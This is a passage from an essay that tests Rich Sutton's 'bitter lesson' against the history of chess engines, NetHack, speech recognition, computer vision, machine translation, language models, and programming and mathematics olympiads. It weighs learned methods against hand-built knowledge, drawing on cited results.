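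MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. The same method also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score about twenty times that of human testers. The table lists what people supplied to each program.

| | Human games | Hand-made features | Board symmetries | Rules inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes |
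| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | No |

Even MuZero depended on some human knowledge and design. It was given the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulated during search. Its designers gave the chess version the last 100 positions instead of the usual eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that required knowing the drawing rules. They also divided the system into a model, a policy and a value estimate. MuZero learned the content of those parts, which is hard to interpret, although researchers have since found familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network.

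MuZero also shows a limit on what search can add. In Go, it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, a hundred times what it had in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate and searching further mostly meant exploring the model's mistakes.

### Stockfish after AlphaZero

Engines like AlphaZero did not replace Stockfish, which suggests that the bitter lesson does not apply to every part of a chess program. Stockfish's developers kept its search but replaced its evaluation in 2020, when Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, a small neural network that first appeared in shogi programs. NNUE runs quickly on ordinary processors because a single move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update its earlier calculation without starting again.

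The developers kept the old hand-written evaluation for five more releases, hoping it might still supply useful inputs to the network or the search. According to their note in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), this never happened. They thought the old code was probably the best of its kind, but it made up about a quarter of the program and had become unimportant to its strength, so they deleted it. A forum post, *sf wiki exploration*, quotes the project's wiki as putting the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network, equivalent to scoring about 19% against it. Version 16.1 (2024) was the first official release without it, and the Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 27 points over the previous version from this and other changes.

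The handcrafted evaluation function closely followed the pattern Sutton described. Experts refined it for years until it stopped improving, and then a learned replacement beat it by a wide margin. The attempt to combine the two also failed, which counts against the idea that adding human knowledge to a learned system always helps.

Stockfish's search, by contrast, still uses alpha-beta with many refinements that people devised. The 2016 version, for example, skipped a line of play if the player would be doing well enough even after passing, on the assumption that passing is worse than making a move. This is nearly always true in chess, but in some endgames passing would be better than any legal move, so the program needed another rule to detect them. Volunteers propose such changes and use compute to test them over large numbers of games, and the results determine which changes are kept.

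Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17 and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The Stockfish team says it continues to dominate engine tournaments. Its developers train its network on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. The network also has new "threat inputs", which directly encode which pieces are under attack. A network could in principle work this out from the positions of the pieces, but putting this small amount of chess knowledge back into the evaluation made the program stronger.

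The leading chess engine is still a hybrid, 29 years after Deep Blue. It now learns how to evaluate positions, while people design much of the search and choose some of the inputs. Sutton's historical claim holds for the evaluation, but chess gives little support to the idea that hand-built parts will disappear. When a program has to judge hundreds of millions of positions a second, an accurate shortcut that saves computation can stay useful however fast the hardware becomes.

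### NetHack

Board games suit self-play unusually well because the rules are exact, games are short, and an opponent of equal strength is always available. NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game from 1987, has none of these advantages. It generates a new dungeon for each game, hides most of it from the player, and ends the game permanently when the character dies. A successful run can take tens of thousands of turns and depends on knowing many odd facts about monsters and objects.

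The NetHack Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, compared hand-written bots with learned ones. The hand-written bots won by a large margin, and no entry came close to finishing the game. Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus later put the difference in median score at more than four to one. In 2023 they trained networks on a huge set of games played by the winning hand-written bot. These networks did considerably better than earlier learned bots, but scaling alone was not enough to match the hand-written bots. Jens Tuyls and colleagues had a more hopeful result that year: the scores of networks trained by imitation rose smoothly with compute.

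Defenders of the bitter lesson can argue that NetHack is where chess was in 1997, and that learned systems will eventually overtake hand-built ones. They may well be right, and experiments from 2023 are weak evidence about what current models can do. But they could make the same argument about any contest that hand-built systems win, so NetHack can count in Sutton's favour only once a learned system takes the lead.

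### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, a year and a half before Sutton's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion from AlphaGo Zero. He had been arguing since 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. Hanson expected progress to depend on many tools and pieces of knowledge, which would accumulate gradually across the economy. Yudkowsky thought a single project with a few good ideas could pull far ahead.

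Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was both simpler and stronger than its predecessors. It had improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had done this in days of training. He argued that this was a counterexample to the idea that accumulated knowledge would slow AI down.

Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms order lists faster than any clerk, and linear regression predicts better than unaided judgement, yet neither brought general AI close. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

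The Go result fits both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views, since each allows that a simple method might master a single game. They disagree about how widely one method will work. MuZero's success at Atari games without being given the rules favoured Yudkowsky's view, while the result of the NetHack Challenge was closer to what Hanson expected. Neither result is much evidence about tasks with no score to maximise. Even in Go, the learned programs had weaknesses that opponents could exploit.

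## Speech recognition and computer vision

A Go program can play as many practice games as its owners can pay for, but a speech or vision system has to learn from recordings or photographs, usually labeled by people. Sutton gives each field one paragraph and says both repeat the pattern he describes in games. His summary of speech recognition is easy to check because several people who built the early systems have left accounts of their work.

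### DARPA's speech programme

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme in speech understanding. A study group led by Allen Newell had recommended that speech systems use more knowledge, at six levels from raw sound through words and sentences to meaning. The group also set targets for 1976. A system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences.

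Carnegie Mellon University entered two systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman entered HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and System Development Corporation (SDC) entered another. SRI also built a system, but ran it only with a simulated word recogniser. Looking back in 1980, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, gave these results:

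| | Sentences tested | Speakers | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

The comparison is rough because an average of 196 different words could come next at any point in HWIM's travel-planning language, compared with 33 in Harpy's, and because Hearsay-II's 9% is two sentences out of 22. But Harpy and Hearsay-II worked on the same task with the same test data, and Harpy was more accurate and faster.

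Hearsay-II was a collection of independent programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as syllables or grammar. They wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could extend or reject them. Harpy did most of this work in advance:

1. People wrote a grammar, a graph of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet.
2. A program compiled all of this into one network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence.
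3. When someone spoke, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and compared each with the nodes that could come next, keeping a running score for every path.
4. After each segment, it dropped every path that scored too far below the best one.

Steps 3 and 4 are called beam search. Harpy kept many paths where the sound was ambiguous and few where it was clear, and typically checked only about 3% of the nodes.

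Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, thought Harpy won for three main reasons. It could keep doubtful paths in its search for longer, it had better rules for the joins between words, and its tests took so little computation that its builders could tune it more. Both wider search and better hand-built knowledge therefore contributed. Raw compute does not explain the result, since HWIM used about 18 times as much as Harpy per second of speech.

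### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model represents speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unobserved states. It specifies the probability that each state follows another and the probability that each state produces a given sound.

Suppose a recogniser has to choose between "say" and "ace", and labels each slice of sound as either a hiss or a tone. The consonant S produces a hiss 90% of the time and the vowel AY produces one 20% of the time; otherwise, each produces a tone. In the model for "say", the speaker starts in S, and at each step stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to AY with probability 0.4. Once in AY, the speaker stays there until the word ends. The model for "ace" has the same probabilities but starts in AY and ends in S.

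The recogniser hears a hiss, a hiss and a tone. "Say" can produce this in two ways:

- S, S, AY: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.1555
- S, AY, AY: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.0576

The total is 0.2131. The same calculation for "ace" gives 0.0082, so this sound is about 26 times as probable if the speaker said "say".

The recogniser also has to consider which words are likely in the first place. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM looked for the word sequence *W* that maximises

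P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

where *A* is the sound, P(*A* | *W*) is the probability of that sound if the speaker said *W*, and P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say *W*. If the preceding words make "ace" a hundred times as likely as "say", as they might in a tennis commentary, "ace" wins by nearly four to one.

People still decide what the states are, but an algorithm can learn all these probabilities. It starts with rough guesses, uses them to estimate which state the speaker was in at each moment of the training recordings, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats.

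IBM started its speech research partly for commercial reasons. According to Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), the company worried that computers might soon be powerful enough for every existing purpose, and someone suggested that speech would use a lot of computation. One of the group's linguists promised to "just make a little grammar" to provide the probabilities of word sequences, but never did. The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting sequences in a large collection of text. Many good sequences never occur in any given collection, so the group combined these counts with those for pairs and single words.

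Jelinek and his colleagues disliked this crude method and were "sure" that something based on grammar would do better. They paid for a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. They also tried giving the model the parts of speech of the preceding words, which did not help. Some more refined models improved on the word counts, but the group judged the gains too small to justify the extra complication, and Jelinek became more convinced of this once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. The evidence for counting therefore came from researchers who had expected grammar to work better.

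### When the statistical systems won

Sutton describes the DARPA programme as a contest in which newer statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat special methods that used human knowledge. The participants' accounts only partly support this.

The programme did produce a system based on hidden Markov models, James Baker's Dragon, which Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated in 1974. Raj Reddy, who led the university's speech group, reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977) that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, against 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy was a cross between the two. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It learned some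 of its pronunciations and sound templates from recordings, with human help.

Reddy's conclusion was almost the opposite of Sutton's. He considered the programme one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge demonstrably made a system both faster and more accurate.

Later accounts disagree about what kind of system Harpy was. Jelinek, whose group attended the meetings but did not compete, puts it among the systems built on templates and hand-written rules, and calls Dragon clearly the best recogniser of the programme. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups Harpy with Dragon as systems based on hidden Markov processes. If that is right, Sutton's summary of the contest is fair. But the descriptions Lowerre and Reddy wrote just after building Harpy make it a hybrid, with a search inherited from a statistical system and knowledge that came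 mostly from people.

Statistical methods did not clearly win until later. Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, recalls that hidden Markov models remained a research tool at Carnegie Mellon and IBM through the 1970s. They began to spread after Bell Labs researchers attended a set of lectures at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1980, and became the preferred technology by the early 1990s. Sutton's lesson still holds, since it concerns the long run, but statistical methods took about fifteen years longer to win in speech recognition than his paragraph implies.

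The winning systems also contained a lot of knowledge. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx recognised speech from people it had never heard before, which earlier large-vocabulary systems could not do. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (1990) explains that Sphinx's builders added knowledge to its hidden Markov models in several ways, including separate sound models for common function words. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reports that Sphinx got 96% of words right with a simple grammar and 82% without one, so the grammar removed more than three-quarters of the errors.

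### Speech systems that learn their own features

Until about 2010, most recognisers first reduced the recorded sound to short lists of numbers. Every 10 milliseconds they took a slice about 25 milliseconds long, measured its energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch, and compressed the result. A statistical model then estimated how well each list fitted each state. Huang and colleagues note that the compression threw away information but still improved those models.

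Deep neural networks at first replaced only the statistical model that scored the sounds, leaving the hidden Markov model around it in place. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups compared the old and new versions in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). One test measured word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken) on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. With 309 hours of training speech, the older model had an error rate of 27.4% and the deep network 18.5%. The older model needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. The more general model therefore needed far less data here, although general methods often have a reputation for needing more.

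Once networks could find useful patterns on their own, researchers went back to simpler measurements of the sound. Huang and colleagues provide evidence for Sutton's account of the cause. They write that the basic learning and decoding algorithms had not changed substantially in 40 years, while the compute available for training had grown about a millionfold since 1976. In 2016 a Microsoft team reached an error rate just under 6% on Switchboard, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

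The next step was to learn from the raw waveform. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook hid parts of each recording and trained a network to pick the missing piece out of several alternatives. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech, the system needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clearly read audiobooks. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned instead from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Even at that scale, its designers used old knowledge about human hearing to set its frequency bands.

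The Open ASR Leaderboard compared more than 60 systems in 2025, and the best had an average error rate of around 5.6% on its English tests. The most accurate systems fed a speech network into a large language model, and many of those speech networks combined convolution with newer components. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, also from 2025, extended the wav2vec approach to more than 1,600 languages and got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. These systems use no hand-written pronunciations or grammar, and no hidden Markov model.

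### Computer vision before 2012

Sutton names edges, generalized cylinders and SIFT features as earlier ways of thinking about vision. Each came from a reasonable idea about what makes an object recognisable.

A generalized cylinder is the solid that a flat shape traces as it moves along a line, possibly changing size. A circle that moves upwards while widening and then narrowing traces a vase. In the 1970s, researchers hoped to describe most objects this way. A person, for example, would be a set of connected cylinders for the trunk, head and limbs. These descriptions are short and readable, but to produce one from a photograph, a program must first find the outlines of the cylinders, which shadows, clothing and other objects break up.

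SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, made a more modest assumption. It describes small, distinctive spots in a picture and does not try to describe the whole object:

1. Blur the picture by different amounts and find spots that stand out at some level of blur.
2. Find the main direction in which brightness changes around each spot, and measure everything else relative to it.
3. Divide the area around the spot into a grid of 4 × 4 cells, and record in each cell how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions.

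This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which stay nearly the same if someone rotates the picture, enlarges it or brightens it slightly. To recognise objects, researchers collected thousands of such descriptions and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. The system already used learning, but it learned from descriptions that people had designed.

Convolution can detect an edge by sliding a small filter along a row of pixels. If the pixels have brightness 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80 and the filter has weights −1, 0, +1, the filter subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right at each position, giving 0, 70, 70, 0. The large values mark the edge. A convolutional network has many such filters in each layer and learns their weights, and therefore which patterns they detect, from examples. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they can detect corners from edges and parts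 of objects from corners. People still choose the sliding-filter structure, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts as a substantial piece of human design.

### ImageNet in 2012

Fei-Fei Li's group assembled ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, and paid online workers to label them. Its annual contest gave each team about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

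In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, whose top-5 error was 15.3%. The next best team used hand-designed features such as SIFT and had an error of 26.2%. The 2011 winner's error was 25.8%, so the leading hand-designed approach had made no progress in a year. AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games.

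The result changed minds partly because of the size of the gap, and partly because the organisers kept the answers to the test images hidden, so nobody could put the result down to a convenient choice of test. In 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues showed that the approach also worked beyond sorting photographs into categories, which sceptics could still call an unusual task. They adapted a network trained on ImageNet to find objects within a scene, and beat the previous best result on a standard test by more than 30% in relative terms, in a field where they thought progress had stalled. By the 2014 ImageNet contest, almost every team used convolutional networks.

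This is some of the best evidence for Sutton's pattern, since experts had worked on the losing features for years and researchers compared both approaches on the same test. But he goes too far in saying that researchers have discarded all the older methods. Popular programs that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs still use SIFT to match points between pictures. Learned systems have started to take over this kind of reconstruction as well. VGGT, which won the best-paper award at the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), is a large network that predicts camera positions and depth directly, with little built-in geometry.

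### Vision Transformers and the return of convolution

Convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together, and if hand-designed features held vision back, this assumption might too. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) using a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in which every element of the input can draw on every other. Their Vision Transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and treats them much like the words of a sentence. When training starts, it has no information about which patches are neighbours.

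The result depended on the amount of training data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images, the two scored about the same. With 300 million, the largest Vision Transformer correctly classified 88.6% of ImageNet's test images with a single guess, against 87.5% for the best comparable convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much compute to train. The Vision Transformer therefore needed enough data as well as enough compute to overtake convolutional networks. With less data, the convolutional networks' built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together helped more than the freedom to learn other patterns.

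Later experiments made this result look less decisive. Hugo Touvron and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of transformer on ImageNet alone, but cropped, distorted and mixed the pictures during training. This raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%. The distortions encode human knowledge, such as the fact that a slightly rotated cat is still a cat, so some of the knowledge that researchers had taken out of the network came back through the training data.

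Convolutional networks benefited from better training too. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network from 2015 with the methods then used for transformers, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with its design unchanged. After a series of design changes, it slightly outperformed a leading transformer of the same size. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind then compared the two at much larger scale in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). Their convolutional networks, trained on about four billion images, reached 90.4%, matching Vision Transformers with similar compute budgets.

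These results support the broad form of Sutton's lesson, since compute and data mattered more than the choice between two general designs. They count against a stricter reading, in which any built-in assumption eventually becomes a handicap. Convolution's assumption is mild and nearly always true of photographs, and so far these networks have still made good use of more compute.

Vision Transformers and convolutional networks both remain in use. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) is a Vision Transformer with seven billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta also used it to train smaller convolutional networks for devices with little computing power.

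### What vision researchers publish

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024), Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins used large language models to score papers from 20 years of CVPR, based on their titles and abstracts, on how well they fitted Sutton's principles. The scores covered five themes, including whether the work favoured learning over hand engineering and whether its method would improve with more computation. Over the two decades, the papers moved towards general-purpose learning and greater use of compute.

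The study is good evidence that vision researchers changed their approach, but weaker evidence that they were right to. Researchers respond to fashion, reviewers and available hardware as well as to results, and a 2024 abstract may use the vocabulary of scaling whether or not scaling made the method work. A language model trained on many texts about deep learning may also detect Sutton's principles more easily in recent wording. The same survey in 2010 would have found a field committed to hand-designed features, two years before AlexNet outperformed them.

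## Language, programming and mathematics

Sutton's essay mentions language processing only in passing and does not mention programming or mathematics, so evidence from these fields tests his lesson on cases he did not choose. Nearly all the evidence from programming and mathematics is also newer than the essay.

### Machine translation

Early translation programs used hand-written rules. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated one that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Later systems had far larger dictionaries and many more rules.

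The French sentence "L'avocat mange une pomme verte" ("The lawyer is eating a green apple") shows why they needed so many. *Avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and French puts the colour after the noun. A rule-based system would handle the sentence roughly like this:

1. Look up each word and list its possible meanings.
2. Work out the grammar: *l'avocat* is the subject, *mange* the verb and *une pomme verte* the object.
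3. Apply a rule that only people and animals eat, which rules out the avocado.
4. Apply a rule that English adjectives go before the noun.
5. Choose between "eats" and "is eating", which French does not distinguish, using another rule.

The rules have exceptions. French speakers also say that a car "eats" petrol, so someone has to amend the third step and then check that the change doesn't cause errors in other sentences.

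Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM replaced rules with word statistics in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They reused the speech recognition formula from Jelinek's group. Given a French sentence *F*, their program looked for the English sentence *E* that maximised P(*F* | *E*) × P(*E*). It learned which words correspond from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

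Suppose the program has learned that "lawyer" becomes *avocat* 40% of the time and "avocado" becomes *avocat* 90% of the time. On that evidence alone, it would translate *avocat* as "avocado". But if "the lawyer is eating" is a hundred times as common in English text as "the avocado is eating", "lawyer" becomes about 44 times as likely as "avocado". The same English statistics favour "green apple" over "apple green", so nobody has to write a rule about where adjectives go.

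A neural translator turns each French word into a list of numbers and adjusts each list based on the others, so the numbers for *avocat* ("lawyer" or "avocado") depend on whether *mange* ("eats") or *mûr* ("ripe") is nearby. It then produces the English sentence one word at a time, calculating a probability for every word in its vocabulary from the French sentence and the English so far. It has no dictionary or separate model of English, and training adjusts the whole network at once using pairs of translated sentences.

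Google switched to neural machine translation in 2016. Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that people comparing translations of simple sentences found 60% fewer errors on average from the new system than from the company's statistical system.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found that neural translation did worse than statistical translation with little training data but better with more. They trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a person's. With about 0.4 million words of training text, the statistical system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6. With 24 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with 386 million, by 31.1 to 28.4. The statistical system had already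 learned its vocabulary from data, so the neural system's advantage came from dropping a milder kind of built-in structure, people's assumptions about how words and phrases in two languages line up.

### Next-word prediction

A language model goes a step further by learning from ordinary text, without translated sentences. It is trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

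In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.8 after "cabinet" incurs a penalty of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.30. IBM's old word counts used only the two preceding words, "the cabinet", and would have favoured "is". To do better, a model has to connect the verb with "keys", four words back. It can reduce its penalty by learning something equivalent to subjects and plurals, without being told about them. Knowledge of geography or arithmetic reduces the penalty on other sentences in the same way.

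Earlier language software divided this work among separate programs. One labelled parts of speech, another drew a tree of the sentence's grammar, and others picked out names or worked out what each pronoun referred to. Many learned from text that linguists had annotated by hand, and some used hand-made dictionaries of word meanings. Large language models have no such separate components. Their designers still choose the network's architecture and how to divide text into tokens. People also wrote most of the training text, though whether that makes it hand-built knowledge is disputed.

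*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that learned to translate without being trained specifically for it. English made up 93% of the words in its training text. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 translated French, German and Romanian into English better than earlier systems that had learned without paired sentences. It was worse at translating out of English. The 2024 findings of the main annual machine translation (MT) contest were subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", where LLM stands for large language model.

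### The informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a hand-designed strategy with a more general model on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The contest had six problems, a maximum score of 600 points and a limit of 50 submissions per problem. A gold medal took about 360 points.

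OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the live contest. It started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI gave it further training on programming. People also designed a strategy for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its scored subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs, and group together programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
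3. Rank the groups using a learned score, with penalties for failed tests. The researchers tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without this strategy. The researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

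| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation spent | 50 | 395.64 |

The strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score. The result with 10,000 submissions shows that o1-ioi had often written good programs but failed to select them. For some problems, o3 checked its fast program itself by writing a slow but reliable one and comparing their answers. OpenAI says this method emerged during training.

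This is close to the pattern Sutton describes, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. o3 had more reinforcement learning and more recent training data than o1-ioi. It also worked on whole problems instead of separate subtasks, and was tested after the competition. Most importantly, OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with the hand-designed strategy. The comparison shows that a better model can do well without the strategy, but the strategy might still have added points.

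Results from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, separate the contributions a little better. o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any selection. Rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised this to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, so the simplest piece of hand-built selection supplied 70% of the gain. o3 reached a rating of 2724.

Hand-designed selection was soon useful again. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues grouped and ranked programs in much the same way, and became the first to reach a gold-medal score using a model with public weights, at the 2025 olympiad. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), specialised training raised one model's single-submission score from 130 to 291. Five rounds of a hand-designed correction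 procedure then raised it to 468, past the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3, although part of that gain must come from allowing up to 50 submissions. Teams with weaker models still have good reason to build such procedures, as Sutton's account of short-term gains would predict.

### Simple and elaborate agent frameworks

An agent framework is the program around a language model that controls when the model is called and what input it receives. Developers have to decide how much of the work the framework should do. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether elaborate frameworks get less out of better models, the premise Sutton's argument depends on.

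In one set of tests, a model had to invent heuristics, or rules of thumb, for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Three existing frameworks, FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo, manage a population of candidate rules, and EoH and ReEvo also tell the model when to combine two rules or alter one. SimpleEvol prompts the model for a new rule, tests it, reports the result and prompts again, with occasional summaries of earlier attempts.

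Zhu and colleagues measured a framework's hand-built structure by adding the number of components that decide what happens next, the number of kinds of request to the model, and the base-10 logarithm of the number of calls. EoH, for example, has two such components, four kinds of request and 828 calls, which gives 2 + 4 + 2.9 = 8.9. They then ran each framework with ten models and fitted a line relating its results to the models' scores on general benchmarks. A steeper line means the framework gains more from a better model.

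| Framework | Hand-built structure | Slope, city routes | Slope, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest model used, SimpleEvol's routes through 50 cities were 4.8% longer than the reference solutions, and ReEvo's were 8.0% longer.

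The slopes probably exaggerate the difference, because Zhu and colleagues scored each framework by 1 divided by its gap from the reference solution. If better models halve the gaps of two frameworks, one from 20% to 10% and the other from 10% to 5%, the first score rises from 5 to 10 and the second from 10 to 20. The framework that was already ahead therefore gets twice the slope for the same proportional improvement. The team also designed both the measure of structure and the framework that did best on it. The ranking does not hold in every test, since GPT-5-mini did better with ReEvo than with FunSearch on delivery routes with 50 customers.

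SimpleEvol needs some structure of its own. When the researchers stopped it from keeping the best rule found so far, its gap on delivery routes rose from 3.1% to 11.5%. When they removed the summaries instead, the gap rose to 7.4%. They ran these tests with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might manage its own records.

### The mathematical olympiad

Mathematics has a more rigid structure. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, is a programming language for writing such proofs and a program for checking them. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), its reputation grew in 2021, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof of his.

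Lean requires proofs even of simple facts about arithmetic. It defines addition by two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + (*k* + 1) = (*n* + *k*) + 1. The first rule does not directly give 0 + *n* = *n*, so that needs a proof. It holds when *n* is 0, by the first rule. If it holds for *k*, then 0 + (*k* + 1) = (0 + *k*) + 1 = *k* + 1, so it also holds for *k* + 1. Lean rejects a proof that leaves out either the case for 0 or the step from *k* to *k* + 1.

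Google DeepMind built its 2024 entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad around formal proof. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, using an approach based on AlphaZero, and learned from those Lean accepted. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a hand-built engine for geometric deduction. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

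At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. They did so without the human translators, geometry engine and Lean proof assistant that DeepMind's systems had used the year before.

The 2024 and 2025 scores differ by only one problem, and they come from different exams. Google DeepMind also gave its 2025 model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems, so its preparation drew on human knowledge. Aristotle, a formal system from the company Harmonic, kept pace with the general models by solving five of the 2025 problems with proofs in Lean. General models overtook the 2024 systems, but the 2025 results do not show that formal proof had become a handicap.

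### New mathematics in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were settling questions that nobody had been able to answer, unlike Olympiad problems, which have known answers. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in that work, as saying, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

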